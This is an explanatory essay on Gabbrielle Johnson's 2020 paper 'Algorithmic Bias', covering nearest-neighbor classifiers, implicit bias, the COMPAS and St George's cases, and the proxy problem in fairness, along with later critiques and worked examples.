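# Gabbrielle Johnson's "Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology"

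## The paper and the background it needs

In *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that bias in machine learning programs and implicit bias in people arise and work in similar ways and resist correction for similar reasons. Neither kind needs a stored stereotype, and neither disappears when a sensitive attribute such as race is hidden, because correlated features act as proxies for it. Johnson concludes that algorithmic bias has no purely algorithmic solution.

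"Algorithmic bias" here means systematic patterns in a program's outputs that track social groups. These patterns often come from the program's data, even though no programmer wrote them in.

### Publication and place in Johnson's work

The philosophy journal *Synthese* published "Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology" online on June 20, 2020, and in print in October 2021. The PhilSci Archive, an open repository for philosophy of science, holds a free preprint.

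Johnson developed the argument as a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles. Her CV of March 2026 lists a talk titled "Algorithmic Bias" as early as March 2017, two years before she completed her PhD with a dissertation called "Cognition and the Structure of Bias." She then spent a year as a fellow at New York University and moved in 2020 to Claremont McKenna College, where she became an associate professor in 2026.

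In the companion piece, *The Structure of Bias* (*Mind*, 2020), Johnson argues against "representationalism," the view that a bias consists in the representations a person has, such as stereotypes. Johnson objects that this view leaves out biases that affect a person's beliefs about other people and behavior toward them even though nothing in the person's mind represents the bias. "Algorithmic Bias" extends the point to machines. Both papers use a broad and deliberately neutral notion of bias, on which bias exists wherever a person or program draws general conclusions from limited evidence. A bias in this sense may be reliable and harmless.

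Scinapse, an academic index, has recorded 105 citations of "Algorithmic Bias." Philosophers of machine learning cite it for the link between algorithmic bias, implicit bias and stereotypes, a subject on which analytic philosophers had written little. Abhishek Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, summarized it for the audience of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute within three months of publication. It is also on *Bias, Fairness, and Justice*, a data science ethics reading list.

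### How a program learns from labeled examples

A machine learning program uses examples to learn how to sort cases, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Johnson builds her argument on supervised learning, which has two phases. In the first, the program receives training data, which consists of examples described by certain features, each paired with its correct answer, called a label. In the second, it uses the features of new cases to assign them labels.

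Johnson uses the example of a program that tells skis from snowboards. The programmer chooses two features, length and width, and measures objects that people have already sorted. Each object becomes a point on a graph of length against width. Skis are longer and narrower than snowboards, so their points gather in a different region.

To classify a new, unlabeled object, the program places it on the same graph and computes its straight-line distance to every training point. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in length and width, so a training object 5 centimeters longer and 12 centimeters wider than the new one is 13 centimeters away. The program then finds the *k* closest points, where the programmer chooses *k*, and gives the new object the label that the majority of them carry. In Johnson's example, *k* is 5 and the nearest neighbors are four snowboards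 and one ski, so the program classifies the object as a snowboard.

This method, *k*-nearest neighbors, is among the simplest in machine learning, and training it involves little more than storing the examples. But it still depends heavily on human choices. People decided to compare length and width but not color, set *k*, and collected the objects. If *k* is 1, a single odd example could determine the answer. If all the skis in the collection were children's skis, the program would associate the label "ski" with short objects, and nothing in the distance calculation would correct the mistake.

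### Implicit bias and how psychologists measure it

Implicit bias in people is a tendency to judge or treat members of a group in stereotypical ways that the person does not endorse or may not be aware of. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, define it more narrowly, as unconsciously formed associations between social groups and attributes such as "nurturing" or "lazy." Psychologists disagree about whether these biases are unconscious, and Johnson notes the dispute but sets it aside. People may not report associations that they disown or don't notice, so psychologists rely on indirect tests, which don't involve asking participants for their opinions. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. A participant sorts words as quickly as possible with two keys, each of which serves two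 categories. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words; in another, the pairings are swapped. Better-known versions of the test concern race or gender. Psychologists interpret faster responses under one pairing as a sign that the participant associates those categories more strongly.

### The evidence the paper starts from

Johnson opens with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Microsoft designed it to imitate the language of a 19-year-old American girl and to learn from the users who wrote to it. The company shut it down sixteen hours later because it had posted tweets that praised Hitler, abused feminists and called 9/11 an inside job. Johnson says Tay inherited its personality from the people it interacted with, which is only partly right. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply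 Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), users reportedly produced some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, and Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability. Tay generated other replies itself. Repeating words on request is not learning, so it is hard to know how much of the episode to count as algorithmic bias.

A study of word associations gives Johnson much firmer ground. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), examined a word embedding, which assigns each word a position in a space of about 300 dimensions according to the words that occur near it in text. They used an existing and popular embedding, GloVe, trained on 840 billion words from the web. They then devised a counterpart to the IAT in which the closeness of two words takes the place of a person's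 reaction time. For a word *w*, a set *A* of pleasant words and a set *B* of unpleasant words, the association score is:

*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over all *a* in *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over all *b* in *B*

The cosine is higher for words that appear in similar contexts, so a positive score means *w* lies closer to the pleasant words. To compare two groups of names, Caliskan and colleagues subtracted one group's average score from the other's and divided by the standard deviation of the scores across all the names. The result is an effect size, and by convention 0.8 counts as large.

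The 32 European American names lay closer to the pleasant words than the 32 African American names did, with an effect size of 1.41. Greenwald's original test, with 26 human participants, had given 1.17. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the "subjects" in their experiment are words, not people. They replicated every IAT result they tried, from the harmless preference for flowers over insects to the association of female names with family and male names with careers. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its US workers who were women in 2015. Some of the embedding's associations therefore accurately reflected who does which job.

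The procedure that builds GloVe uses how often words occur together and contains no instruction about race or gender, so the obvious source of these associations is the patterns in the text. This is the kind of origin Johnson has in mind, and it is the clearest of her cases. But the experiment doesn't show which texts are responsible. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) developed a method for tracing them. The experiment also leaves some doubt about the comparison with *implicit* bias. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the measure captures explicit and implicit bias together. The objection is fair, since the open web contains plenty of prejudice that its writers would readily admit. An embedding also only records associations, and it can't affect who gets a job until someone builds it into a system that screens applicants.

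The oldest case did involve decisions about people. Geoffrey Franglen, a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to take over the first screening of applicants. Lowry and Macpherson recount in *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial, that Franglen analyzed how the admissions staff made their choices and modified the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not record race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The commission was a public body with legal powers, though Johnson's wording suggests it was part of the school. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied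 an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and merely reflected the one already in the system, which makes St George's a good example for Johnson's purpose. It suits her less well in how the program discriminated. Joe Collier, one of the two lecturers who reported the program to the Commission, came upon a colleague using it in 1986 and asked him to change one applicant's entries. Collier (2020) recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* that the applicant scored 19 when entered as male and Caucasian, which meant an interview, and 37 when entered as female and non-Caucasian, which meant rejection. Sex and ethnicity were thus explicit inputs with their own weights. Although the program was modelled on the staff's past decisions, anyone who inspected it could have found the discrimination, and Johnson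 is mainly interested in biases that no one could find by looking for an explicit rule. The example is still consistent with her claim, which is only that biased outputs do not entitle us to infer racist or sexist code, and that bias can emerge from innocuous code combined with regularities in the data.

Johnson also cites findings that Google's advertising system showed men more ads for coaching toward high-paying jobs than it showed women, and that face recognition software was less accurate on women, African Americans and younger people. She gives more space to COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Courts in many parts of the United States used it when ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated it in 2016. The reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to public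 records of new arrests over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 defendants, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but scored medium or high | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Rearrested, but scored low | 27.99% | 47.72% |

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica had assembled its data. Correcting it lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction has little effect on the error rates in the table, so the disparity remains.

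ProPublica reported that COMPAS risk scores derive from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records, and that the manufacturer, Northpointe, would not disclose its calculations. Outsiders could not tell whether the weights came from training data, an expert's judgment or a mixture of the two. Johnson notes that race was not among the inputs, though other inputs collectively correlated with it.

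Part of the disparity may also be arithmetical. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. Johnson cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) that when two groups differ in this way, no imperfect predictor can satisfy all three of a set of plausible fairness conditions. The first, calibration, requires that, for example, about 60% of the people assigned a 60% risk in each group go on to reoffend. The other two require that reoffenders receive the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. The proof applies to human judges as much as to software. Unequal errors are therefore not enough to show that the formula contains a prejudice, explicit or implicit, but they don't rule one out either, since arrest records may themselves reflect unequal policing.

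Johnson would have preferred to explain the mechanism of bias with one of these real systems, but companies keep many of them secret, and some algorithms are so opaque that even their programmers cannot say why they produced a particular result. She therefore makes her argument with the nearest-neighbor program, in which every step can be inspected.

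## How a bias can exist without a stored stereotype

### The age example

Johnson then imagines an engineer who wants a program that predicts whether someone is good or bad with computers. The engineer thinks age is relevant, so each training example consists of a person's age and one of the two labels. Because age is the only feature, the distance between two people is the difference between their ages. Most of the "good" labels belong to younger people and most of the "bad" ones to older people. If a new person is 72 and four of the five people closest in age are labeled "bad," the nearest-neighbor program labels the new person "bad" too.

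Johnson describes three ways the data could come to look like this. First, the engineer might collect them at a library on a day when high-school students are teaching social media to residents of an assisted living facility. That sample would contain too many skilled young people and too many older people who struggle. Second, the sample might be representative, but a prejudiced person might label competent older people "bad." Third, the sample might be representative and the labels accurate, because older people in that society really are worse with computers on average. This trend would not be evidence about their natural abilities, since discrimination could have produced it, for instance if employers trained only their younger staff.

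Better methods would fix an unrepresentative sample or prejudiced labels, but they would only make an accurate record of an unequal society more exact. Johnson suspects that many of the real cases she cites result from such records. Her examples are more mixed, though. The St George's admissions program imitated the decisions of staff who discriminated, so it is closer to a case of prejudiced labels.

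The program contains no statement that older people are bad with computers. Its instructions are to find the five people in the training data closest in age to the new person and count their labels. If the engineer reversed every label in the training data, the same instructions would favor the old over the young. No training example contains the generalization either, since each records only one person. Yet the program sorts people as if it had stored the stereotype. Johnson calls a bias "truly implicit" when a system behaves this way but nothing in it represents the stereotype.

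The program judges a new case directly from individual training examples, without working out a generalization from them. A skeptic could reply that the examples together still store the stereotype, but they do so only as a pile of receipts stores a monthly total that nobody has added up. A decision tree, which learns a series of yes/no tests, might learn from the same data to ask "Is this person over 62?" and answer "bad" whenever the answer is yes. That is an explicit rule about age, even though no programmer wrote it. The same data can therefore produce a truly implicit bias in one program and an explicit rule in another. Johnson welcomes this flexibility, and she thinks deep neural networks are unlikely to contain anything close to an explicit stereotype.

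### Jan's two colleagues

In the human version of the example, one colleague helps Jan, an elderly academic, join a Zoom interview, saying that Jan is elderly and that elderly people are bad with computers. Another colleague also helps Jan but cannot say why, and she says she believes elderly people are as good with computers as anyone else.

Both colleagues infer from "Jan is elderly" that "Jan is bad with computers." Johnson uses "bias-construct" for whatever states and processes take a person from the first belief to the second. In *Unconscious Perception and Unconscious Bias*, Johnson (2023) calls the belief that Jan is elderly the bias-input, the conclusion that Jan is bad with computers the bias-output, and the behavior that follows a bias-action. The man's bias-construct is his general belief about elderly people, together with the reasoning that applies it to Jan. The woman's is unknown.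 She may hold the same belief unconsciously, or she may remember many individual people and judge Jan by the ones Jan most resembles, as the nearest-neighbor program does. In the second case, her bias is truly implicit.

An unconscious belief is a stored state that the woman cannot access, whereas a truly implicit bias involves no such state. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, compares a truly implicit bias to a chess player's habit of getting the queen out early. The player chooses every move consciously, but the habit exists only as a pattern across the moves, and the player is baffled when an opponent complains about the constant scheming.

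Either explanation would lead the woman to help Jan, so we can't tell from the story which is true. Johnson claims only that the woman's mind might work like the program. That possibility is enough to count against the representationalist definition of bias, but it is not evidence that many people have biases without stored stereotypes.

Psychological studies have not settled whether people's biases depend on stored stereotypes. People's answers to direct questions often diverge from their results on the Implicit Association Test, and the results often surprise them. This suggests that the biases are unconscious, but people may be concealing or underrating their attitudes. Hahn and Gawronski found in 2019 that participants could predict their results before taking the test if they paid attention to their gut reactions. Johnson replies that a gut reaction is a bias-output, and that noticing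 one does not reveal the bias-construct that produced it. She concludes that existing studies do little to show that the bias-construct is either conscious or a genuine mental representation. The studies also cannot show that stored stereotypes are absent, so how common truly implicit bias is in people remains unknown.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

Both cases fall under Johnson's broad notion of bias, which covers all induction, or reasoning from limited evidence. Such evidence always fits several incompatible conclusions, which philosophers call underdetermination. Something besides the evidence must therefore favor one conclusion over the others, and Johnson calls this bias.

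Johnson takes vision as her model for this kind of bias. The eye receives a flat image, in which a shaded disk could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. The human visual system treats it as a bump because it assumes that light comes from above. A robot navigating around obstacles would need a similar assumption. The assumption is usually right on land because sunlight comes from above, but Johnson points out that deep-sea creatures would do better with the opposite one, since their light often comes from below. It also misleads people into seeing depth in a flat drawing with suitable shading.

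A small calculation shows why no learner can do without such assumptions. Suppose a program has three yes/no features from which to predict whether someone is good with computers. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible kinds of person. A rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The program has seen five of the eight kinds:

| Over 65 | Office job | Plays video games | Good with computers |
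|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | no |
| no | no | yes | ? |
| yes | no | yes | ? |
| yes | yes | yes | ? |

The five known answers rule out 248 rules and leave eight, one for each way of filling in the three question marks. Each question mark is "yes" under four of these rules and "no" under the other four, so the data give no reason to prefer either answer. A sixth observation would leave four rules, which would again split evenly on each of the two kinds still unseen.

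The program needs a preference to choose among rules that fit the observations equally well. If it prefers rules that use a single feature, the only one that fits is that people are good with computers if and only if they are 65 or younger. If it also considers more complicated rules, it could choose "good if 65 or younger, or if they play video games." Both rules match all five observations, but they give different predictions for anyone over 65 who plays video games.

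Computer scientists call such a preference an inductive bias. The machine learning researcher Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a program without one cannot generalize beyond the examples it has seen. "Algorithmic Bias" does not cite Mitchell, though Johnson later described his work as perhaps the closest historical counterpart to her view.

### From unavoidable assumptions to stereotypes

Johnson then makes the stronger claim that, because discrimination has shaped society, programs that learn from society will "inevitably" adopt and perpetuate assumptions that encode problematic stereotypes. This does not follow from the need for assumptions alone. As the table shows, both learners described above have an inductive bias, but only one treats all older people alike.

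Johnson completes the argument by adding the condition that the program aims at predictions that match "our current social landscape." If it does, and the stereotype matches a real trend that the program's other features do not already explain, ignoring the trend will make its predictions worse, so training will tend to favor rules that follow the trend. This is a good argument, but people choose the program's aim, so "inevitably" is too strong without the condition. For example, a rule that puts all older residents in one class would not help a library that wants to know which of them would benefit from a computer course.

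The argument also conflates two meanings of "bias." The nearest-neighbor program's inductive bias is the assumption that people of similar ages have similar skills, which favors neither the young nor the old. The bias against older people comes from the data. Johnson describes biases as "non-evidential assumptions," but a pattern learned from accurate examples rests on evidence. She could answer that the data and the distance calculation together turn too little information into a definite verdict in Jan's case, as the assumption that light comes from above does in vision. This fits her view that a bias is whatever plays that role. But Mitchell's argument shows only that the neutral assumption is indispensable.

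The analogy with vision is also limited because the robot's assumption has no effect on the sun, whereas a program that keeps older people out of computer jobs helps preserve the trend it learned. Johnson recognizes this when she says that people will have to build a society that such assumptions no longer fit before the assumptions go away.

### Whether bias is always a fault

Most people use "bias" as a criticism, and the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition reflects this. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), he defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, such as the norm of believing what the evidence supports. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he also recognizes an innocuous sense of the word, as when someone calls a coin biased.

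Johnson originally defended her neutral notion of bias by arguing that if all bias were bad, the alternative would be a kind of objectivity that makes induction impossible. This does not refute Kelly, who can say that assumptions that violate no norm are not biases in the critical sense. Her later objections are stronger. She notes that a person who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" systematically departs from a norm but is not biased. Conversely, the assumption that light comes from above seems to be a bias that violates no norm. Kelly explains good biases as violations of a presumed norm of treating like cases alike. A donkey between two identical bales of hay has to break that norm to avoid starving, and it would seem biased if it did so systematically. Johnson takes the donkey as support for her own view, because nothing about the bales determines which to choose.

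Johnson returned to Kelly's book in comments that Claremont McKenna College (2025) lists as "Bias, Norm, and Function." In his reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly argues that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination. For example, a father might see another child win a race and still award the prize to his own. The evidence settles who won, and his bias consists in disregarding it. Such cases suggest that not all bias consists in resolving underdetermination, though bias may still exist wherever induction does.

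Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a non-pejorative sense of "bias". If this is right, Johnson's neutral notion is a technical one rather than an existing meaning of the word. Johnson can accept this because she presents her project as refining a messy concept for theoretical purposes. The case for truly implicit bias also doesn't depend on whether Berker is right, since a person or program can depart systematically from a norm without storing a stereotype.

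### Biased data and biased algorithms

Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, objects that Johnson considers only biased datasets and so avoids the question of whether algorithms themselves can be biased. Stinson defines an algorithm as a set of rules for a particular task. Her clearest example is *k*-means, a standard method that divides data into *k* clusters by placing *k* centers so that the total distance from the data points to their centers is as small as possible. Suppose the data consist of a large, spread-out group and a small group far away, and *k* is 2. The method may place both centers inside the large group and in effect treat the small one as outliers. A simple change to the objective gives each group its own center, and since the data are the same, the difference comes from the algorithm.

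Stinson's best-known case is less clear-cut. When Britain cancelled its 2020 school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, an algorithm adjusted the grades teachers had given. If no student at a school had ever received the top grade, A*, the model could not predict one for anyone there. Stinson blames the model because the historical records were complete. But those records also reflect unequal schooling, which is the kind of source of bias Johnson has in mind.

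More recent work on language models supports Stinson's general point. These models first split text into pieces called tokens, and users often pay by the token. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (Boisnard, 2026) compared translations of the same sentences and found that Arabic required between 1.6 and nearly 4 times as many tokens as English, depending on the system. This variation shows that design matters, although developers derive token vocabularies from text dominated by English.

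The objection accurately represents the paper, which describes the code as seemingly innocuous and locates the problem in the data. But Johnson's own example can accommodate the objection. Suppose an accurate sample includes only two older people who are good with computers, among many of similar age who are not. If the program compares each newcomer with the five nearest neighbors (*k* = 5), those two can never outvote the other three, so it labels every older newcomer "bad." If *k* is 1, a newcomer closest to one of the two is labeled "good." The choice of *k* therefore determines whether any older person can be labeled "good," even though the program stores no stereotype. Stinson has identified another source of truly implicit bias, and her examples are not evidence against the existence of such bias.

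### Where people and programs may differ

Yang, in *The Landscape of Bias* (2025), accepts that the nearest-neighbor model explains how some human biases arise but argues that it cannot explain how much they vary. The IAT's test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, averages only about 0.50, whereas a trained algorithm always gives the same output for the same input. Human bias also varies with emotion. In one experiment, participants who recalled experiences of anger or disgust then showed more bias against an outgroup, even though the groups in the test were fictitious. The model can explain changes caused by new experiences, because these add examples to memory, but a bad mood adds no examples. Yang concludes that some other mechanism must also be involved, such as one that makes unpleasant memories easier to retrieve.

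The contrast is weaker than it looks. Low reliability may partly reflect a noisy test rather than a changing bias. Many language models also choose words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. And Johnson does not need a complete model of the mind, because she uses the nearest-neighbor program to show that a bias needs no stored stereotype. Yang's evidence counts against the stronger claim that human implicit bias consists entirely of similarity to remembered cases.

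Johnson leaves open three further possible differences between people and programs. Theories of meaning might show that a program's label "bad with computers" does not have the same content as a person's thought. Theories of responsibility might show that people deserve blame for their biases in a way that programs cannot. And human biases might be essentially emotional, which could undermine the comparison if machines have no emotions.

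The question about emotion is the most pressing, because on one existing theory the answer is yes. Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Epistemic Therapy for Bias in Automated Decision Making*, follow the philosopher Tamar Gendler in treating human biases as "aliefs," belief-like dispositions with an emotional component, and warn against direct analogies between human and machine bias. The Zoom example avoids the problem because its output is a belief about Jan's abilities. But in Johnson's 2023 version a colleague dislikes Jan, and Johnson notes that research on whether people are aware of their biases deals almost exclusively with likes and dislikes. The comparison with programs is therefore weakest for the kind of bias this research has studied most.

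### Indirect tests of language models

Language models seem to resemble the colleague who denies the stereotype, because they can express neutral views about social groups while making choices that follow stereotypes. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such choices in everyday situations. A language model wrote 20 personas for each of several groups defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, with names, backgrounds, personalities and preferences. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then played each persona and chose between two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The researchers excluded scenarios whose wording hinted at the group characteristic under test, and measured the gap between the groups that chose an action most and least often.

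They tested 804 pairings of an activity with a group characteristic and found 506 statistically significant disparities. One pattern recurred across 20 scenarios that offered a formal and an informal way to communicate. Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas.

These numbers do not measure how often such disparities occur, because the researchers were searching for them and generated up to three new scenarios when a pairing showed no significant disparity. With four attempts at a 5% significance threshold, chance alone could produce about 150 cases, so most of the 506 are probably real.

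The study is evidence of hidden bias, but it does not show that the bias is truly implicit. Alexander and colleagues did not compare GPT-5.4's choices with its stated views. The evidence that models express little bias but still act on it comes from earlier work they cite. The choices also do not reveal the bias-construct. The model may represent the stereotype internally, or the pattern may emerge from many numerical weights that do not represent it. The stereotype may even be explicit in the personas' written backgrounds and preferences. To establish that a bias is truly implicit, researchers would have to rule out stereotypes in the personas and then examine the model for any internal representation of the stereotype.

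## Why removing a protected attribute does not remove the bias

### The Proxy Problem

A protected attribute is a feature, such as race, sex or age, whose use in decisions is restricted by law or morality. Johnson argues that keeping race out of a program's data often fails to stop it from discriminating by race. This is because of proxy attributes, which are seemingly harmless features that correlate with the protected attribute and can stand in for it. She calls this difficulty the Proxy Problem.

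Suppose a bank wants a program to decide who is eligible for a mortgage. Its programmers filter out race, but the program must still predict the outcome as reliably as the data allow. If race, zip code and the outcome all correlate with one another, zip code may add little to the prediction while race is available. Without race, zip code may be the best predictor left, so training gives it more weight. Neighborhoods are often racially homogeneous, so decisions based on zip code can closely resemble decisions based on race, even though nobody intended this.

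Johnson removes age from the computer-skills program in the same way, replacing it with a person's degree of trust in Fox News, whose median viewer was 65 according to a 2016 report. She assumes for simplicity that trust in the channel rises with age. The program now compares people by their trust in the channel and has no data on their ages, but it is still more likely to label older people "bad with computers."

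The human version is a third colleague of Jan's. The other two start from the belief that Jan is elderly, but this one never thinks about Jan's age. He knows that Jan really trusts Fox News and concludes that Jan is bad with computers. He endorses no stereotype about older people and may never notice that trust in Fox News is related to age. Training him to disregard people's ages would not change his reasoning.

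However, his bias differs slightly from his colleagues', because a proxy reproduces a bias only to the extent that it correlates with the protected attribute. He would underestimate a 25-year-old who loves Fox News but not an 80-year-old who distrusts it.

### How much of the gap remains

In a small example, groups A and B have 100 people each, and everyone lives in one of two districts. In both districts, 90% of A and 60% of B would repay a loan.

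| | Members of A | Members of B | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | 72 + 12 = 84% |
| South | 20 | 80 | 18 + 48 = 66% |

A bank has 100 loans to give and wants as many as possible repaid. If it knows each person's group, it gives every loan to people in group A. If it knows only their district, it gives every loan to residents of North, so A receives 80 loans and B receives 20. The gap is smaller but still large, even though living in North does not make anyone more likely to repay.

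Some gap would remain even if the bank could foresee exactly who would repay. Of the 150 people who would, 90 are in A and 60 are in B, so if the bank distributed 100 loans among them at random, on average 60 would go to A and 40 to B. The last two columns below show what share of the people who would repay receive a loan.

| What the bank knows | Loans to A | Loans to B | Repayers served in A | Repayers served in B |
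|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| District only | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| Who will repay | 60 | 40 | 67% | 67% |

If the lender could predict perfectly who would repay, people who would repay would have the same chance of a loan in either group. If the lender knows only the district, that chance is four times as high in A as in B. Most members of B who would repay live in South and are denied loans because of their neighbors.

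*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) makes the general point behind the third row, that any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce a correlation between the outcome and a protected attribute. Unequal results from a system that was not given the attribute are therefore weak evidence of a proxy. Comparing people whose outcomes were the same is more informative. ProPublica did this for COMPAS, which was not given race, and found a large racial disparity among defendants who were not rearrested. But this comparison does not identify which inputs carried information about race, and the groups' different rearrest rates may account for part of the disparity.

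If the bank in the example also hid the district, it would have to choose at random, and each group would receive about 50 loans. Real lenders have many more features, so removing one still leaves others that can serve as proxies. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that denying a program the obvious proxies leads it to less intuitive ones. A proxy may also combine several features that each reveal little about the protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting proxies, distinguishes these complex proxies from simple ones such as a zip code.

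Prince and Schwarcz also state a condition that is less explicit in Johnson's account. They consider proxy discrimination by machine learning virtually inevitable when the protected attribute contains predictive information that the permitted data do not capture more directly. If a bank's records of income and debt already explained the whole correlation between race and repayment, using zip code as a substitute for race would not make the program's predictions more accurate. The Proxy Problem is thus most serious where the permitted data are least informative about what causes the outcome.

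At the other extreme, everyone in A might live in North and everyone in B in South. Hiding the group would then change nothing. In *Learning to Discriminate*, Davies and Douglas consider this possibility in criminal sentencing. If race correlates with recorded reoffending, a machine learning tool might construct a perfect proxy for race from its other inputs. They argue that, on some accounts of why discrimination is wrong, using such a tool would be worse than using a traditional one that tracks race imperfectly, and perhaps as bad as explicit racial profiling. The argument does not establish that any existing tool has a perfect proxy, but it shows why knowing that race is not among a tool's inputs is little help in judging whether using the tool is wrong.

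### The hard proxy problem

Removing the proxies for race requires knowing which features count as proxies, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, calls the definition "far from obvious." "Algorithmic Bias" uses a first-pass definition, on which a proxy is any feature that someone or something uses because it correlates with another. This definition makes proxies extremely common. A program that recognizes dogs in photographs uses pixel values as a proxy for shape and shape as a proxy for being a dog. Officials use calls to a child abuse hotline as a proxy for actual abuse. Johnson accepts this result but adds in a footnote that the features that make proxies useful for explaining discrimination go deeper than this definition.

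She later called the question of what those features are the "hard proxy problem." Correlation alone is too broad a criterion, because almost any useful feature correlates to some degree with some protected attribute. It also doesn't distinguish what a feature could do from what a program does with it. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* adopts a distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use from Tschantz's *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022). For example, a zip code might reveal an applicant's race very accurately and still have no influence on the decision.

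Johnson published her answer to the question in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025 as "The Hard Proxy Problem: Proxies Aren't Intentional, They're Intentional." In the title, the first "intentional" means deliberate, and the second has the philosophical sense of being about something, as a belief can be about Paris. Johnson argues that a feature can be about a protected group even if nobody chose it for that purpose. She draws on anti-individualism, the view in philosophy of mind that what a mental state represents depends on its surroundings and history as well as on what is inside the thinker's head.

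An early version of Johnson's theory appears in a 2021 talk announcement by YFile, York University's news site. It held that proxies represent protected attributes if and only if their nature depends on discriminatory practices against marginalized groups. The published version, which the legal scholar Deborah Hellman quotes in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), a draft for a New York University colloquium, puts this in terms of explanation. Hellman reports that Johnson considers a feature a proxy for a protected group when the decision-maker's use of it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against that group.

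The loan example shows how much Johnson's theory of proxies differs from a statistical definition. If landlords in North once refused to rent to members of B, and the districts have stayed divided since, the district is a proxy for the group. If members of B instead settled in South because they liked the coast, the district is not a proxy, even though the bank makes the same 100 loans to the same people.

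The theory also does not require the feature to still correlate with the group. Suppose past discrimination left South poor, and A and B now live there in equal numbers. A bank that avoids South because it is poor would still be using a proxy for B, even though half the people it turns away belong to A. Johnson calls the focus on correlation a "red herring." This result will seem right to someone explaining how a pattern of exclusion arose, but it is less helpful for identifying which applicants now face discrimination.

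### Three tests and two cases

Hellman compares Johnson's theory with two rivals by applying them to the same cases. In the first case, the law prohibits life insurers from using genetic information. (US federal law actually covers health insurers and employers, and state rules for life insurers vary.) An insurer's program has no genetic test results, but it uses information about whether an applicant belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In the second case, which Hellman calls "Unintentional Redlining," a bank's program has no information about race but uses zip codes to predict repayment, and it disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. The name refers to lenders' past practice of deliberately refusing to serve Black neighborhoods.

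For Prince and Schwarcz, a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group is proxy discrimination if its usefulness derives "at least in part" from the fact that it does so. Their statistical test is whether the feature it uses would still predict the outcome after controlling for the protected attribute.

Their own version of the insurance case shows how selective this test can be. The Facebook group in that version campaigns to give African Americans better access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership would probably stop predicting claims once the model controlled for genetic risk, so it counts as a proxy for genetic risk. It would predict claims just as well after the model controlled for race, provided that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial differences in life expectancy. Membership therefore does not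 count as a proxy for race, even though African Americans bear much of the harm.

Under US constitutional law, discrimination depends on intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a woman challenged a state law that placed every qualifying veteran ahead of every qualifying nonveteran for civil service jobs. She had repeatedly ranked below male veterans with lower test scores. Almost 98% of veterans were men, and the effect on women was foreseeable. The Supreme Court still held that a legislature has a discriminatory purpose only if it acts at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," the harm to the group. On this approach, veteran status would be a proxy for sex only if the legislature had chosen it to disadvantage women.

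The tests give different verdicts on Hellman's two cases:

| What makes the feature a proxy | Support group | Unintentional redlining |
|---|---|---|
| Its usefulness comes from its correlation with the attribute | Proxy | Disputed |
| Someone chose it in order to select by the attribute | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |
| Past discrimination explains whom it picks out | Probably not a proxy | Proxy |

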